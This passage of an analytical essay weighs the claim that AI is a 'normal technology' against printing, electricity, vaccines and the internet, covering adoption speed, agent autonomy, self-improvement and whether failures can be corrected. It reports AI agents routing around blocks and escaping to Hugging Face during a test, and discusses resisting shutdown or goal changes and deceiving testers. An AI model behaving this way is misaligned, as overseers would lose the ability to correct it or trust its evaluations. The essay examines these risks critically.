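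*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that the boldest users, not the most cautious, will set the speed of adoption. A hospital may take years to buy a sepsis tool, but its doctors can type questions into ChatGPT today. The reply cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The questions differ, but hardly by enough to explain the gap. Alexander, who is a doctor, says the higher figure feels right, but he works in the San Francisco Bay Area, where doctors probably use AI more than most.

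The reply's more important claim is that only a few adopters matter for the most extreme outcomes: AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation, know how to use AI and already use their own latest models. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis, so their essay offers little response to the claim about armed forces.

Alexander and his colleagues also doubt that the speed limits are permanent. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades spent on self-driving cars may reflect how inefficiently earlier AI learned. This is a good answer about driving, but learning more efficiently wouldn't remove every delay. A study of how a drug affects people after ten years would still take ten years, even with a brilliant researcher running it.

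Others accept the slow timetable but dispute what it shows. In *AI is not normal technology*, the blogger oliviahelens grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about jobs in 2035, but says it does not follow from gradual effects that AI belongs with past technologies. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, adds that people turned to mental work when machines took over physical work, and asks what they will turn to when machines do the mental work too. If AI replaces most human labour, even over several decades, it will have done something unlike anything earlier technologies did.

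### Four comparisons

Electricity and vaccines became safer because people could see what had gone wrong, stop it, and change their methods before the next failure. Whether people can do this depends on how fast a technology spreads, whether it does things nobody told it to do, whether it can speed up its own development, and how large its failures are.

| | Printing | Electricity | Vaccines | Internet | AI |
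|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of spread | 205 European cities in about 50 years | About 40 years to power half of US factories | Over 4 million polio injections in under four weeks | About 14 years from public web to a billion users | About 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in under three years |
| Acts without instruction | No | No | Only if live virus spreads | Some programs spread by themselves | Yes: agents choose their own steps |
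| Improves itself | No | No | No | No, but it helps engineers share work | Partly, under human direction |
| Failures stay small enough to correct | Usually, but not the religious conflict | Yes | Yes, if the harm is visible and doesn't spread far | Technical faults usually; social harms are harder | So far |

### How fast AI is spreading

ChatGPT reached about 100 million users in two months. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of these users were curious people trying something new, and note that a year later the number had grown only to about 200 million. Growth then sped up, and in October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week.

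Businesses have been slower to adopt AI. The share of US firms that use it rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, measured by the same Census Bureau survey question, according to the Minneapolis Federal Reserve's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. If the share keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, half of all firms will use AI in a little under five years. That would be far faster than electricity spread through factories, but the survey counts a firm as a user even if it only drafts a few emails with a chatbot.

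AI's gains have been slow to appear, as David's study would lead us to expect. The consulting firm McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their profits had stayed at 37 percent. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised programmers' activity by up to 180 percent but the number of software releases by only 30 percent, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and find customers.

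People have taken up AI faster than they took up printing or electricity, but most firms haven't yet reorganized around it. This fits the economic forecast in *AI as Normal Technology* fairly well. Slow adoption by firms is much less reassuring about rare disasters, because a company can train a dangerous system even when hardly any other firm uses AI. Rapid spread isn't always dangerous either. Officials could still stop polio vaccination after the Cutter incident, because vaccines don't resist a recall.

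### Acting without instruction

AI agents choose their own steps, so they can work out a new approach when people block the first one. A printing press prints only the pages that someone sets in type. Live poliovirus and the program that disabled thousands of computers in 1988 could both spread without anyone's help, but neither could work out another way to spread when people blocked it.

METR measures how much AI agents can do alone by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finding the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a length of 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent, but even after a 20 percent cut GPT-5's figure would be nearly three hours. In May 2026 METR put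 an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its current tasks are too short.

METR's tasks have clear goals and computers can usually check the results, whereas much office work depends on unwritten knowledge and other people's cooperation, so the figures don't mean that AI can replace someone for two working days. A 50 percent success rate is also poor for most jobs. If an agent has to complete ten such tasks in a row and its chances on each are independent, it will complete all ten about once in 1,000 attempts.

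Unreliability limits AI's usefulness more than its capacity for harm. A business can't employ an agent that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. But an attacker who needs only one success could run 1,000 copies and have about a 63 percent chance of getting it.

This is the most important difference between AI and the four earlier technologies, because it bears on why people could correct those technologies' failures. An insulated wire stays insulated until it wears out, but an agent blocked from one route may look for another, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that limited permissions and better monitoring can handle this. They may be right, since the safeguards in July were weaker than they could have been, but people will have to build those controls because they can't assume that AI will be as passive as a printing press.

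### Can AI improve itself?

In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic claims that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company accepted in May. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Humans still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the September figures. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it now has an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the intern completed successfully.

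These are the companies' own measurements, and both companies benefit if investors believe that their models are improving quickly. Still, no printing press ever helped to design a better one. A year earlier, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025) that AI was improving "bits of the next AI" but not yet improving itself. That still seems about right, although the parts that AI improves have become much larger.

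If AI were already speeding up its own development a great deal, overall progress should be accelerating. On an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch puts the average since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so progress has been fast but fairly steady. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

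A simple calculation shows how large claims about AI's share of the work can be consistent with steady progress. Suppose AI does part of the research instantly, while people do the rest at their old pace. The speed of research is then multiplied by

1 / (1 − AI's share of the work)

If AI's share of the work is 26 percent, research goes 1.35 times as fast. At 80 percent it goes 5 times as fast, and at 99 percent, 100 times. The work left for people prevents large speedups until very little of it remains. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on bottlenecks, but it also means that slow acceleration today is weak evidence against rapid acceleration later. Alexander and his colleagues make a similar point in response to the claim that change will be continuous. They argue that continuous change can still be very fast, just as the face of Mount Everest is continuous but too steep to ski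 down safely.

Makrehchi proposes five signs that AI has broken with the pattern of earlier technologies. One is evidence that AI systems substantially improve their own training or deployment without human oversight. The companies' reports don't meet this standard, because people still choose the goals and supervise the work. But they come much closer than they did in early 2025, when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI development would probably become more automated only gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think self-improvement would overcome the obstacles to building and using powerful AI, but they admit in a footnote to their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if it happens.

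### Learning from failures

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom argued that people can't deal with threats of extinction by trial and error. They learned to handle dangerous animals, car accidents, epidemics and even wars by suffering losses and then changing their behaviour. That works only if somebody survives to make the change, so people have to foresee a threat of extinction and prevent it the first time.

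A failure might also be impossible to correct, even if everyone survived at first. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought that regards turning on a badly aligned superintelligence as irreversible. Bostrom argued in a later book that such a system would stop people from replacing it or changing its goals, because either would keep it from achieving the goals it already had. A faulty power line, by contrast, cannot stop the power company from switching it off.

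Narayanan and Kapoor reply that organizations adopt technology in steps. They consider a thought experiment in which an AI system, told to make as many paperclips as possible, takes over the world's resources. They argue that such a system would have been given smaller jobs long before anyone gave it that much power. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Only systems that behaved sensibly would get more responsibility.

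Bostrom's claim and this reply are compatible, because nobody can learn from an extinction but people can learn from smaller failures that come before it. Those smaller failures help only if they reveal the fault that would cause the extinction. People would notice early if a robot took every order literally. But a system might behave well whenever it is tested and badly only when it has enough power to succeed. More tests would not reveal that fault, even though 1,000 tests would almost certainly reveal a fault that shows up in 1 percent of them.

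Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading AI models have already shown some deceptive behaviour. They treat deception as an engineering problem, and note that developers can detect it by examining a model's internals and by using other AI systems. Developers do have these advantages, which polio investigators lacked. Whether they are enough depends on how well the methods work on systems more capable than today's, which engineers have no experience with.

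Their reply is also weak because AI can pose risks during development. Their guide says that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. That is true of a sepsis tool, which can't harm patients until a hospital uses it, but OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had decided whether to trust them. Cautious customers can't protect anyone from a system that escapes before it goes on sale, so stepwise adoption has to begin inside the laboratory, where competition between companies may leave less time for each step.

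So far, AI failures have been small enough to correct, partly because the systems involved could do so little. That record is reassuring about systems like today's, but less so about systems that could keep people from correcting them.

### A disagreement about history

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Mark Fisher and John Severini ask why people disagree about whether advanced AI will transform society, leaving aside whether it would be good or bad. They argue that technical knowledge can't settle much of this dispute. They call those who expect AI to transform society transformationalists and those who doubt it sceptics. Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, while weak ones think it is only likely. The disagreement depends on whether intelligence needs a biological body, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and how technology progresses over the long run.

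The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes the boldest claim about long-run progress. He accepts that any single technology improves quickly and then levels off, but he thinks each new technology builds on the last and improves more steeply, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. He traces this pattern back to the Big Bang. Fisher and Severini think such claims carry a heavy burden of proof. They also warn that believing them can help make them come true, because companies and governments that think a transformation is inevitable will race to achieve it first.

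Knowing how a language model works doesn't tell anyone what the next fifty years will look like. Extrapolating from past trends can also mislead. In the early 1900s, the historian Henry Adams started from the rate at which coal production was doubling and predicted that the pace of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Anyone who extends METR's measurements decades into the future is similarly assuming that a trend will continue.

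But Fisher and Severini's account fits the economic dispute better than the safety dispute. Researchers can find out now, without a theory of history, whether an agent looks for another route when someone blocks the first, and whether a test can catch a model that deceives its developers.
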